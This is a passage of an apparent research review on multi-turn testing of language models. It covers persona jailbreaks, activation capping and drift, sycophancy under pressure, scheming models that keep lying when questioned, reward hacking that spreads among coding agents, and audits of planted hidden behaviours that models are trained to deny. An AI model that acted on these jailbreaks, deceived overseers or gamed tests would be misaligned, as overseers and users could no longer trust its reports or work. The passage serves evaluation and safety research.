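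The further a model was from the assistant end of the axis after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful reply in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis can account for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the square of the correlation). Models that stayed close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies.

The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. Both had the same conversational structure, so the difference must come from the content of the role. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that leaving the assistant character makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

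Even the correlation may partly reflect the content of the roles. Those least like the default assistant included zealots and narcissists on both Gemma and Llama, so they may have been worse people on average. A cleaner test of structure would use the same harmful questions to compare benevolent characters that are equally unlike the assistant with no character at all. If the benevolent characters also failed more often than the plain assistant, taking on a role would itself contribute to the failures.

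In red-teaming, one persona can't represent role-play as a whole because results depend too much on the character chosen. A tester who tried only the angel persona could conclude that a model resists personas and miss how it behaves as a demon.

### Activation capping as a causal test

The correlation leaves open whether position on the axis causes harmful replies or merely accompanies them. To test this, Lu and colleagues left the prompts alone and limited how far the activations could move from the assistant. They call the method activation capping:

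$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\left(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\right).$$

The threshold τ is close to the assistant's usual position. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If a token's position on the axis is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2v, raising the position to 5. The correction applies only when the model moves too far from the assistant, and it changes only the part of the activations that lies along the axis.

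Capping a single layer was not enough, so Lu and colleagues capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports a fall of roughly 50% in its summary. Both figures probably overstate the effect slightly, because the researchers chose the best settings partly by their results on these same jailbreaks.

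The prompts were identical with and without capping, so their content can't explain the fall. This is good evidence that moving away from the assistant contributes to harmful replies, but that movement accounts for only part of the personas' effect. A 60% fall from the original range of 65.3% to 88.5% would leave a rate between 26% and 35%, far more than the 0.5% to 4.5% that the questions produced alone. The remaining effect may come from the harmful content of the personas or from aspects of a character that a single direction doesn't capture.

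### Does role-play hide the harm from the model?

A model might comply because the fiction prevents it from distinguishing a harmful request from a harmless one. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by writing a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They recorded the average difference in activations between the two groups, first for plain requests (r) and then for requests inside the role-play prompt (δ). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they compared the two differences with

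$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. The value was measured at the words of the request and again at the tokens that introduce the model's answer.

In the three models that allowed a full comparison, when role-play had overturned a refusal, ρ was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, ρ at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. The activations therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but much less of that difference remained at the start of the answer.

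This is evidence against the idea that fiction simply disguises the request, but it doesn't decide between Wei and colleagues' two explanations. A model can detect the harm and still comply, either because it is following a competing instruction or because its refusal training never covered that form of request.

Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations at the start of the answer. In prompts without a persona, undoing the scenario's average effect reduced harmful compliance on new requests by 54.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 71.7 points in Gemma 2 9B. But this steering also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edits seem largely to change how readily the models refuse any request, whereas Lu and colleagues' steering often changed the answer without producing a refusal.

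### Drift without an attack

A model can also leave its assistant character when nobody assigns it another one. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and the target models received no system prompt. To check that the results did not depend on which model played the user, they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in that role.

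The coding and writing conversations caused little drift. In the therapy-like conversations and those about the model's own nature, all three target models moved much further from the assistant, whichever model played the user. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept them near the assistant. Disclosures of emotional vulnerability, demands for an account of the model's inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away.

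Drift can lead to harmful replies. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with activation capping, Qwen hedged throughout and did not encourage the delusion. They found similar effects in conversations with users in emotional distress.

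Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a possible counterpart of this drift using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, few of which are active at once. Some features were active when Gemma 3 4B was immersed in a persona or a story, but much less active when it spoke as the detached assistant. Strong emotion from the user sometimes activated this immersive mode without any request for role-play, and the model became theatrical. Gemma entered the mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. The number of turns needed to reveal the change may therefore differ between models.

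### Does length alone wear a model down?

The coding conversations did not drift, so not every extra turn weakens the assistant character. Lu and colleagues examined the effect of individual messages by trying to predict the model's position on the axis from the meaning of the user's latest message. They measured success with R², the share of variation a prediction accounts for. The latest message predicted the position of the next reply well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

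The contrast is informative because there are at least two ways in which messages could cause drift. If x_t is the model's position after the user's message q_t, they are

$$x_t = f(q_t)+\text{noise} \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_t = x_{t-1}+g(q_t)+\text{noise}.$$

In the first equation, the latest message largely determines the model's position, regardless of its previous position. In the second, each message shifts the model from its previous position, so many small shifts can add up. If the second equation were the better description, the latest message should predict the change in position between replies well, and it doesn't. The first equation can easily produce a low R² for these changes, because each change also depends on the message before.

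Conversation history may still matter despite these figures. Some of the successful prediction probably reflects the four subjects, since a message about a programming error identifies a coding conversation, where the model tends to stay close to the assistant. Earlier turns also influence what the user writes next, as when a user complains that the model is still hedging. Long conversations could therefore cause drift by leading to messages that a user would not otherwise send.

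A direct test would be to take a late message from the original conversation, send it in a new one, and compare the model's position on the axis in the two conversations. Wei, Lee and Erichson came close to this with their shortened attacks, but they measured harmful compliance, not movement along the axis.

Lu and colleagues' conversations also stopped at 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied each session at several points, set the coding task aside and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of equal length.

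A judge scored how closely the answers matched an assistant's usual style, from 0 to 3. In a test of 23 models on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. After a coding session, for example, a model might name Python as its favourite language when it would otherwise have said it had no preferences. Among newer models, the shift ranged from 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5 to almost none in GPT-6.

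Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the shift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. This is further evidence that the shift does not build up slowly as a session gets longer. Real sessions had a similar effect to the model's actual history even when they were shuffled or came from an unrelated task, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the particular sequence of events.

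The findings need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' stable coding conversations, because the measurements differ. Lu and colleagues measured the activations behind answers to coding questions, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model itself. The size of Ding and colleagues' effect also depends on the judge. In an audit, five judge models disagreed even about whether the average shift was towards or away from the usual assistant style. Naming a favourite language is harmless, so the study gives no reason to think that long coding sessions make models more willing to help with harmful requests.

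### Assigned personas that fade

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues found movement in the opposite direction. They gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A system prompt told each model to stay in character and never reveal that it was an AI, and the conversations ran for more than 100 rounds.

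Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one set of conversations made up of interview questions about the character and another made up of ordinary requests, such as recipes and travel plans. At ten points in each conversation, they added test questions to a copy of the conversation so far. The safety questions came from XSTest, a collection that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python script.

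At first, the models with personas refused fewer dangerous requests than the same models without personas. As the conversations continued, their refusal rate rose toward that of the models without personas. The characters' style and knowledge also faded, especially in conversations about ordinary tasks. By the end, an automatic search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one.

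Differences in where the models started and what users asked them explain much of the conflict with Lu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues started with the default assistant persona and found that certain subjects moved the model away from it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues started with an assigned character and, in half of the conversations, gave the model the kind of practical task that keeps it close to the assistant persona.

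Lu and colleagues saw the same return in one of their own conversations. They assigned Qwen the role of an information broker involved in insider trading, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After a series of harmless requests for explanations and practical guidance, its activations moved back to the assistant's usual range. When they then asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused half the time.

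The features Danilov and colleagues identified suggest why the return may be easy. At the three depths they examined in Gemma 3 4B, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-play personas, but only one, seven and four with the characters in stories. An assigned persona therefore seems to retain much of the assistant. They did not test harmful requests, so it is unclear whether story characters also lack more of the assistant's safeguards than assigned personas do.

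The results from interview conversations are harder to reconcile. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen, playing an information broker, about its background, the model moved further from its assistant persona. A hundred questions of that kind should have kept Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models in character, yet those models refused dangerous requests more often as the interviews went on.

The system prompt may have lost influence as the conversation grew. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models attended less to the system prompt after several turns and followed an assigned persona less closely. If so, length itself makes the model safer here, by weakening the instruction that made it unsafe. A tester who assigns a persona once and waits a hundred rounds before asking the harmful question could then miss a failure that was visible at the start.

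The two studies also measured safety differently. Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, while Lu and colleagues used a judge to assess whether the reply was harmful. When asked how to "snipe" a local politician, a model playing Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with people. That answer is harmless, but it doesn't count as a refusal. Some of the models' apparent lack of safety at the start may therefore be a difference in style.

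Over time, the models also refused more of the harmless requests in the interviews, but not in the task conversations. They may therefore have returned to safer behavior in the interviews partly because they were refusing more requests in general. To find out, researchers would have to judge the harm in the interview replies and measure the models' positions on the Assistant Axis as the interviews progressed. If harmful replies became less common while the models stayed far from the assistant on that axis, that distance would be a poor guide to risk in long role-play.

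## Experiments with persistent questioning and with peers

In their interviews, Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked a fictional character about its life but did not dispute the model's earlier answers. Socratic questioning involves disputing such answers. The term covers at least three activities: asking a model for its reasons, challenging a correct answer, and cross-examining a model about something it did. They need separate tests because a change of answer means something different in each.

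### Asking for reasons

In a classical Socratic refutation, the questioner gets someone to agree to several claims and then shows that they conflict. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) is the closest test of this on language models. It presented models with five false statements, such as that the Moon landing was fake or that 2 + 2 = 5. When a model rejected a statement, the tester chose the next challenge based on the model's reply. One kind of challenge used the model's own concessions to argue against its position.

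In the Moon-landing conversation, the tester got the model to admit that its convictions were statistical products of its training data, then argued that the model therefore couldn't be sure about the landing. The model finally called it "reasonable" to accept the false claim. DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped defending 2 + 2 = 4 after similar questions about knowledge and certainty.

These conversations show that such a path exists, but not how often a model takes it. Sokol and colleagues also counted suspending judgement as a failure, although doing so is at least consistent for a model that has accepted a sceptical premise. Some of their other successes had little to do with questioning. For example, Gemini accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the tester argued that friends should trust each other.

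Catching a model in a contradiction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, kept moral dilemmas the same and varied how the prompt organised the task, such as the order in which the model gave the parts of its answer. Two structured versions of the task produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. A tester who finds two conflicting answers should therefore check whether the model also contradicts itself when the question and layout stay the same.

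The reasons a model gives may not explain its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cites experiments in which models wrote fluent justifications that left out what had driven their predictions. Asking for reasons can reveal an unsafe argument, but it can't show that the argument caused the behaviour.

### Challenging a correct answer

The evidence is much better on what happens when a user insists that a model is wrong. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user first asked the question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer or opinion for three turns, either by simply repeating it or by introducing it with one of eight fallacies or four emotional appeals.

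The table shows how often the model ended up endorsing the pushed answer, excluding conversations in which it already endorsed that answer at the start.

| Subject of the question | Ended with the pushed answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the pushed answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
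| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Each logic puzzle came with an easy and a hard question about the same set of clues, so only the question changed. Every model gave in more often on the hard question, by 7 to 43 percentage points.

Most of these failures came from models that didn't know the answer. On the hard puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they usually failed the puzzle, and in only 3.5% when they usually solved it. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the wrong answer. So on puzzles, insistence mostly reveals a lack of ability. The 77% for personal choices is harder to interpret because those questions had no correct answer.

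Persistence added little, since 84% of the conversations that ended with the pushed answer had reached it immediately after the first push. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than fallacies (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%).

Yang and colleagues did not include a control in which the user asked again without suggesting an answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this control matters. In its tests, a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a false assertion from the user changed 15% to 34%. Some of the changes that follow a challenge would therefore happen whenever a model is asked to reconsider.

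### Fixed questions and questions adapted to the target

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared fixed test questions with questions from a tester model trained against each target. The three tasks were making a model retract a correct answer, making it forget a preference the user had stated earlier (such as a dietary restriction), and making it produce harmful text.

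The fixed questions for the first two tasks came from public test collections. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the tester, a small Qwen3 model, to write the adapted questions, rewarding it whenever the target failed. The table compares the fixed questions with those of a trained tester that wrote two messages per conversation.

| Target model | Retracts a correct answer: fixed | Retracts a correct answer: adapted | Forgets a preference: fixed | Forgets a preference: adapted |
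|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.6% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 43.8% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 5.0% | 16.2% |

The test collection dates from February 2024, and on the first task its fixed questions had almost stopped finding failures in models released within about a year. The adapted questions still found failures in these models. A developer using only the fixed questions would have seen a perfect score for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave in to the trained tester about half the time.

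The memory task fits this pattern less well. The fixed questions exposed more failures than the adapted ones in three of the five models, and their average failure rate was higher, at 25% against 19%. With only 20 fixed questions, one answer changes a model's failure rate by five percentage points. Even so, Huang and colleagues overstate the weakness of fixed tests when they describe them in general as finding "few or even no failure cases".

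The budgets were also very unequal. The trained testers needed up to a few thousand queries to each target, and for the first task they trained on the same 73 questions that Huang and colleagues used to measure success. This overlap is less of a problem than it would be in an ordinary exam, because the aim was to find failures in that particular model. Testers that trained on a single question still succeeded about 30% of the time across the set. The same small model succeeded less than 3% of the time without training, so the right instructions alone were not enough.

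On the first task, the tester learned to rely on one stock challenge, repeating an answer back to the model and saying it was wrong. That challenge could serve as a fixed question for the same model. The old tests seem to have failed because they were written for other models, rather than because their questions were fixed.

This success seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that the wording of a challenge hardly matters. But Yang and colleagues tried 13 scripted forms of pressure, while reinforcement learning can search thousands of messages for one that works. Huang and colleagues also tested older, smaller models, and they rewarded the tester when set phrases such as "I made a mistake" appeared, so an apology that left the answer unchanged may have counted as a failure.

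More turns did not help the trained tester much. On the harmful-text task, it succeeded 60% to 96% of the time with one message and 18% to 66% with two. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer conversations make it harder to credit the reward to the right message during training. If so, the success rate dropped because the tester was trained less effectively, and the targets may be no safer over two turns than over one.

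### Cross-examining a model about what it did

A tester can also ask a model about its own earlier actions. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, asked models follow-up questions after staged tasks in which they had acted deceptively. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers.

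*When Agents Collude* (2026) uses an older version of this test. A trading agent receives inside information about a merger, trades on it and hides the reason from its manager. The manager later mentions that the merger is public and asks whether the agent knew beforehand. The judge is told that the agent knew, and counts a misleading omission as deception. Because the truth is known, this scoring is more reliable than asking a judge whether an answer sounds honest. The test also extends to teams, where the manager questions the agents responsible.

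These interviews include only models that have already deceived someone. The resulting rate measures how often models keep lying when questioned, but it is little evidence of how well questioning would find a deceptive model among honest ones. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same questions of models that had done nothing wrong. Some of those models might also confess, since Huang and colleagues' tester got models to admit mistakes they had not made. A confession after persistent questioning is therefore weak evidence unless a record of the model's actions confirms it.

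A denial is also hard to interpret. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated, and in 97% of them the agent recognised in its written reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. Models varied widely in what they then told the user. When a cue led agents to expect a reviewer, they prepared a justification and cheated anyway, so an interviewer may get an answer the agent worked out in advance.

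### Socratic questions in a debate between models

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) compared Socratic questioning directly with other formats, though all were forms of debate or review. Three models answered the same harmful request, read one another's answers and replied again, for three rounds. In the Socratic version, GPT-4o mini also asked for evidence, examples and clarification. In another version, a "devil" attacked each answer and an "angel" supported it.

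The table shows the share of all replies that the judge, Llama Guard, classified as unsafe. The requests came from HarmBench. The first group was small models from Mistral, Meta and Microsoft, and the second was Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and a small version of DeepSeek R1.

| Arrangement | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no review | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each model revises its own reply | 32.9% | 37.0% |
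| Debate among peers | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Debate with Socratic questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |

Socratic questioning made the models safer than any other format did. GPT-4o mini's safety training doesn't seem to fully explain this, since a weaker open model in the same role also improved safety. Larger models benefited from debate too. In a peer debate with two other models, Grok 4's share of unsafe replies fell from 5.5% in the first round to 0.5% in the third.

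For a tester, however, the important replies are the hidden failures, which started safe and became unsafe. These occurred even while the average improved. In the first group, the Llama and Phi models often gave short, cautious first answers, then produced unsafe material as they responded to the others. The debate with a devil and an angel caused the most changes of this kind. Socratic questioning caused fewer, but they came sooner.

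So the format that made answers safest was not the one that found the most hidden failures. This is probably because the devil attacks every answer, including a refusal, whereas a Socratic questioner can ask about a refusal without demanding that the model abandon it. Song and colleagues found that Llama Guard can mistake harmless replies for harmful ones, so some of the changes may be false alarms. Llama Guard did better when Asad and colleagues compared its judgments with human labels.

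Repetition matters here as well. When the second group answered each request three times independently, 42.8% of the replies were unsafe, but 53.1% of the requests received at least one unsafe reply. Asad and colleagues compare the debate's average with these figures, which is reasonable for measuring safety. To learn whether debate reveals more failures than repetition, they would need to count the requests that received an unsafe reply during the debate but none in the independent tries.

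Debate also reveals little about a model that barely takes part. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered the harmful requests with brief refusals and hardly engaged with its peers, and only about 1% of its replies were unsafe in any format. No study yet seems to have compared Socratic questioning with role-play or escalation on the same objectives and with the same budget.

### The choice of partner

A debate's result may depend on which models take part. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of the same model and some between different models. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, so that similar replies have similar numbers.

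Debates between copies began in much the same place and ended in a region typical of the model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. They appeared even when the copies had no sides to argue. To measure how far a partner draws a model away from its usual region, they calculated

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{\langle m_{A|B}-s_A,\; s_B-s_A\rangle}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}.$$

Here s_A and s_B are the final positions of models A and B when each debates a copy of itself, and m_(A|B) is A's final position after debating B. A value of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual position, and 1 means it has moved all the way to it. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's partners began commenting more on the conversation itself, while GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering.

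These values probably overstate the partner's influence. The position s_A appears in both parts of the numerator, so random variation in s_A would push α above 0 even if the partner had no effect. The models also moved substantially in directions unrelated to their partner's usual position.

Ko and Geiping measured shifts in style and opinion, which were not necessarily unsafe. But conversations between models can end in behaviour that nobody requested. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made largely of symbols. If a model can pick up its partner's style, a flattering critic might also find fewer faults than a hostile one. Researchers reporting peer-critique results should therefore identify the critic as precisely as the target.

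### When one agent's cheating spreads

Peers can also introduce a failure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

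Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The 4% baseline may be too low, because teams whose records filled up naturally with only honest work had probably received problems on which cheating was less tempting. Planted records avoid this bias, and the effects were still very large with them. When the record contained no cheat, 44% of Luna agents cheated, compared with 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%.

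Luna's high starting rate of cheating seems to come from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Some of the apparent effect of being in a team therefore comes from the team's instructions.

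Vaid also tested whether the cheat had to come from someone else. All 84 agents copied it when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The experiments on small requests before larger ones left open whether a precedent has to be the model's own to have an effect. In this test it didn't, and a teammate's precedent was slightly more effective.

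The effect depended heavily on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see that a cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 Luna agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But in the same experiment on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Tests of peer influence therefore need a variety of tasks as much as tests of role-play do.

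### Detecting a failure and causing one

Vaid's results are relevant to peer critique because a critic usually leaves the faulty work where other models can read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record as examples. Other agents then saw them, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated.

The harm done by the rejected examples is less certain, because this experiment had no group that saw an empty record, and Luna's rate with an empty record ranged from 6% to 44% depending on the instructions. An experiment that changed only the record gives better evidence that rejection helps. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%.

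Criticism worked much better when it came early. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated. A tester who wants to know whether peer critique prevents failures should therefore vary the timing of the criticism as well as its content.

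Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found both effects in a different set-up. They trained two small models until the models cheated on coding tests, then showed the models' code to 14 other models as reference material for new tasks. A program confirmed each cheat by checking that the code used a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one. When given ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 84.9% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 76.5% and GPT-5.5 on 0.4%.

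That order looks like the reverse of Vaid's, where only the Claude model never cheated. The versions and tasks differed, so neither study supports a general ranking of developers. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error message, it too went on to cheat in 14.5% to 24.9% of those conversations, depending on how many examples it had seen. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

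Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should spread from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent sees k earlier solutions. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that it solves the task properly when none are. While cheats are rare, their share among the accepted solutions is multiplied at each step by roughly

$$R = \frac{k\,\theta}{u}.$$

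With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is about 0.6 when agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, so cheating dies out. If they solve only 40%, R is 1.25 and cheating grows. The agents are equally willing to copy in both cases, but on hard tasks there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. A group test on easy tasks could therefore miss a failure that spreads on hard ones.

When models acted as reviewers instead, they blocked most of the cheats. But most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the weak test, much as the "accepted" label influenced Vaid's agents. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. A reviewer's count of detected failures can therefore miss real failures and include false ones, as any other judge's can.

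To tell whether a critic detected a failure or caused it, a tester can save the target's answer before any peer sees it and have the critic assess that copy, since any fault in it must predate the peers' involvement. If the fault appears only after the exchange, the tester can run the target alone for the same number of turns, and then show it the peer's text without saying where it came from. Vaid tried something close to the last step with agents working alone. An anonymous snippet of cheating code raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, and saying that it came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference.

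## Audits for planted behaviours and in staged situations

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a fault. Saving the target model's answer before its peers see it can show when a fault appeared, but it doesn't help distinguish these two cases. Researchers can measure how often audits miss faults by planting faults in a model and counting how many audits fail to find them. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, does this for 13 sets of auditing tools.

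### Planting a fault and training a model to deny it

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, an invented assistant, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. Another grows steadily more excitable as a conversation goes on, which a single-turn test can't show.

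Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method trained the model to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. They trained one model per behaviour for each of the four combinations, 56 models in all.

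The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. There was no penalty for wrong guesses, so the scores count misses but not false alarms. For example, an agent that included flattery in every list would always be marked right on the flattering models.

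### Changing who speaks

By default, the agent could write the target's system prompt and chat with the target over several turns. Using only these abilities, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues then added three more formats. In text completion, the model continues a fragment of plain text, such as the opening of an article, with no user or assistant roles. In user sampling, the model writes the next user message, as in the Taboo experiments. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model must continue from there.

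Each format came in two versions. In one, the agent wrote its own prompts. In the other, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the whole batch.

| Format added to ordinary chat | Agent writes the prompts | Helper model writes many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Not tested |
| Text completion | 34.5–35.0% | 58.0% |
| User's side of the dialogue | 34.5–35.0% | 53.2% |
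| Started reply | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6% |

The three formats did not help an agent that had to use them unaided, but all three helped a great deal when the helper model did the writing. Their ranking matters less, since a gap of five or six points could easily change with a different set of 14 behaviours. Tools that read or alter activations did not match the helper-written formats, even on the models where those tools helped most.

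### Variety, format and number of replies

A success rate near 35% is weak evidence that variety matters and structure doesn't, because the agent often ignored the formats. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When it could start the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

The study did not test a helper model that writes many varied messages for ordinary chat. If such a helper also found more than half of the behaviours, the change of speaker would hardly matter. The helper it did test also let the agent see many more replies for the same nominal budget, because the 25,000-token limit didn't include text that the tools returned. As with repeated sampling in attack tests, part of the gain may come simply from the larger number of replies.

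Variety can still do something that repetition can't. Suppose, as an invented example, that a behaviour appears on one topic in 20 and always appears there. Asking about a single randomly chosen topic 20 times finds it with a chance of only 5%. With 20 independently chosen topics, the chance is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

In one similar planted behaviour, the model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With the helper, it found the behaviour in 15 runs using text completion and in 15 using started replies. It found it in 14 using a tool that describes the model's activations in words. The agent seems mainly to have needed a hint about the subject. These results may overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and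 colleagues developed them on 12 models, including this one.

The model that favours Anthropic researchers was not among those 12, and it gives better evidence that changing the speaker helps. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this behaviour, and tools for examining the model's internals didn't help. When the agent used helper-written prompts that had the target write the user's turns, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on one trained on demonstrations. The target wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated users from different companies. This format suits the behaviour because it shows what kind of user the model predicts, and the behaviour depends on who the user is.

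### Faults learned from documents and from demonstrations

The helper-written formats succeeded mostly on the models trained on documents. On those models, text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are the same size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained from demonstrations.

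A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's behaviour tends to write similar material when it continues plain text. An auditor can therefore use text completion to recover the training material without provoking the behaviour. This is useful, but it gives little information about faults that the training data doesn't describe.

On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 added tools scored below ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of planted fault best resembles the faults of future models. A habit that a model picks up while learning to complete tasks seems closer to a fault planted through demonstrations than to one planted through documents, so the hardest group is probably the safer guide. Even that group may be too easy,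 because training for one narrow behaviour changes a small part of a model, and faults that arise more gradually could be more diffuse.

### Where staged conversations helped

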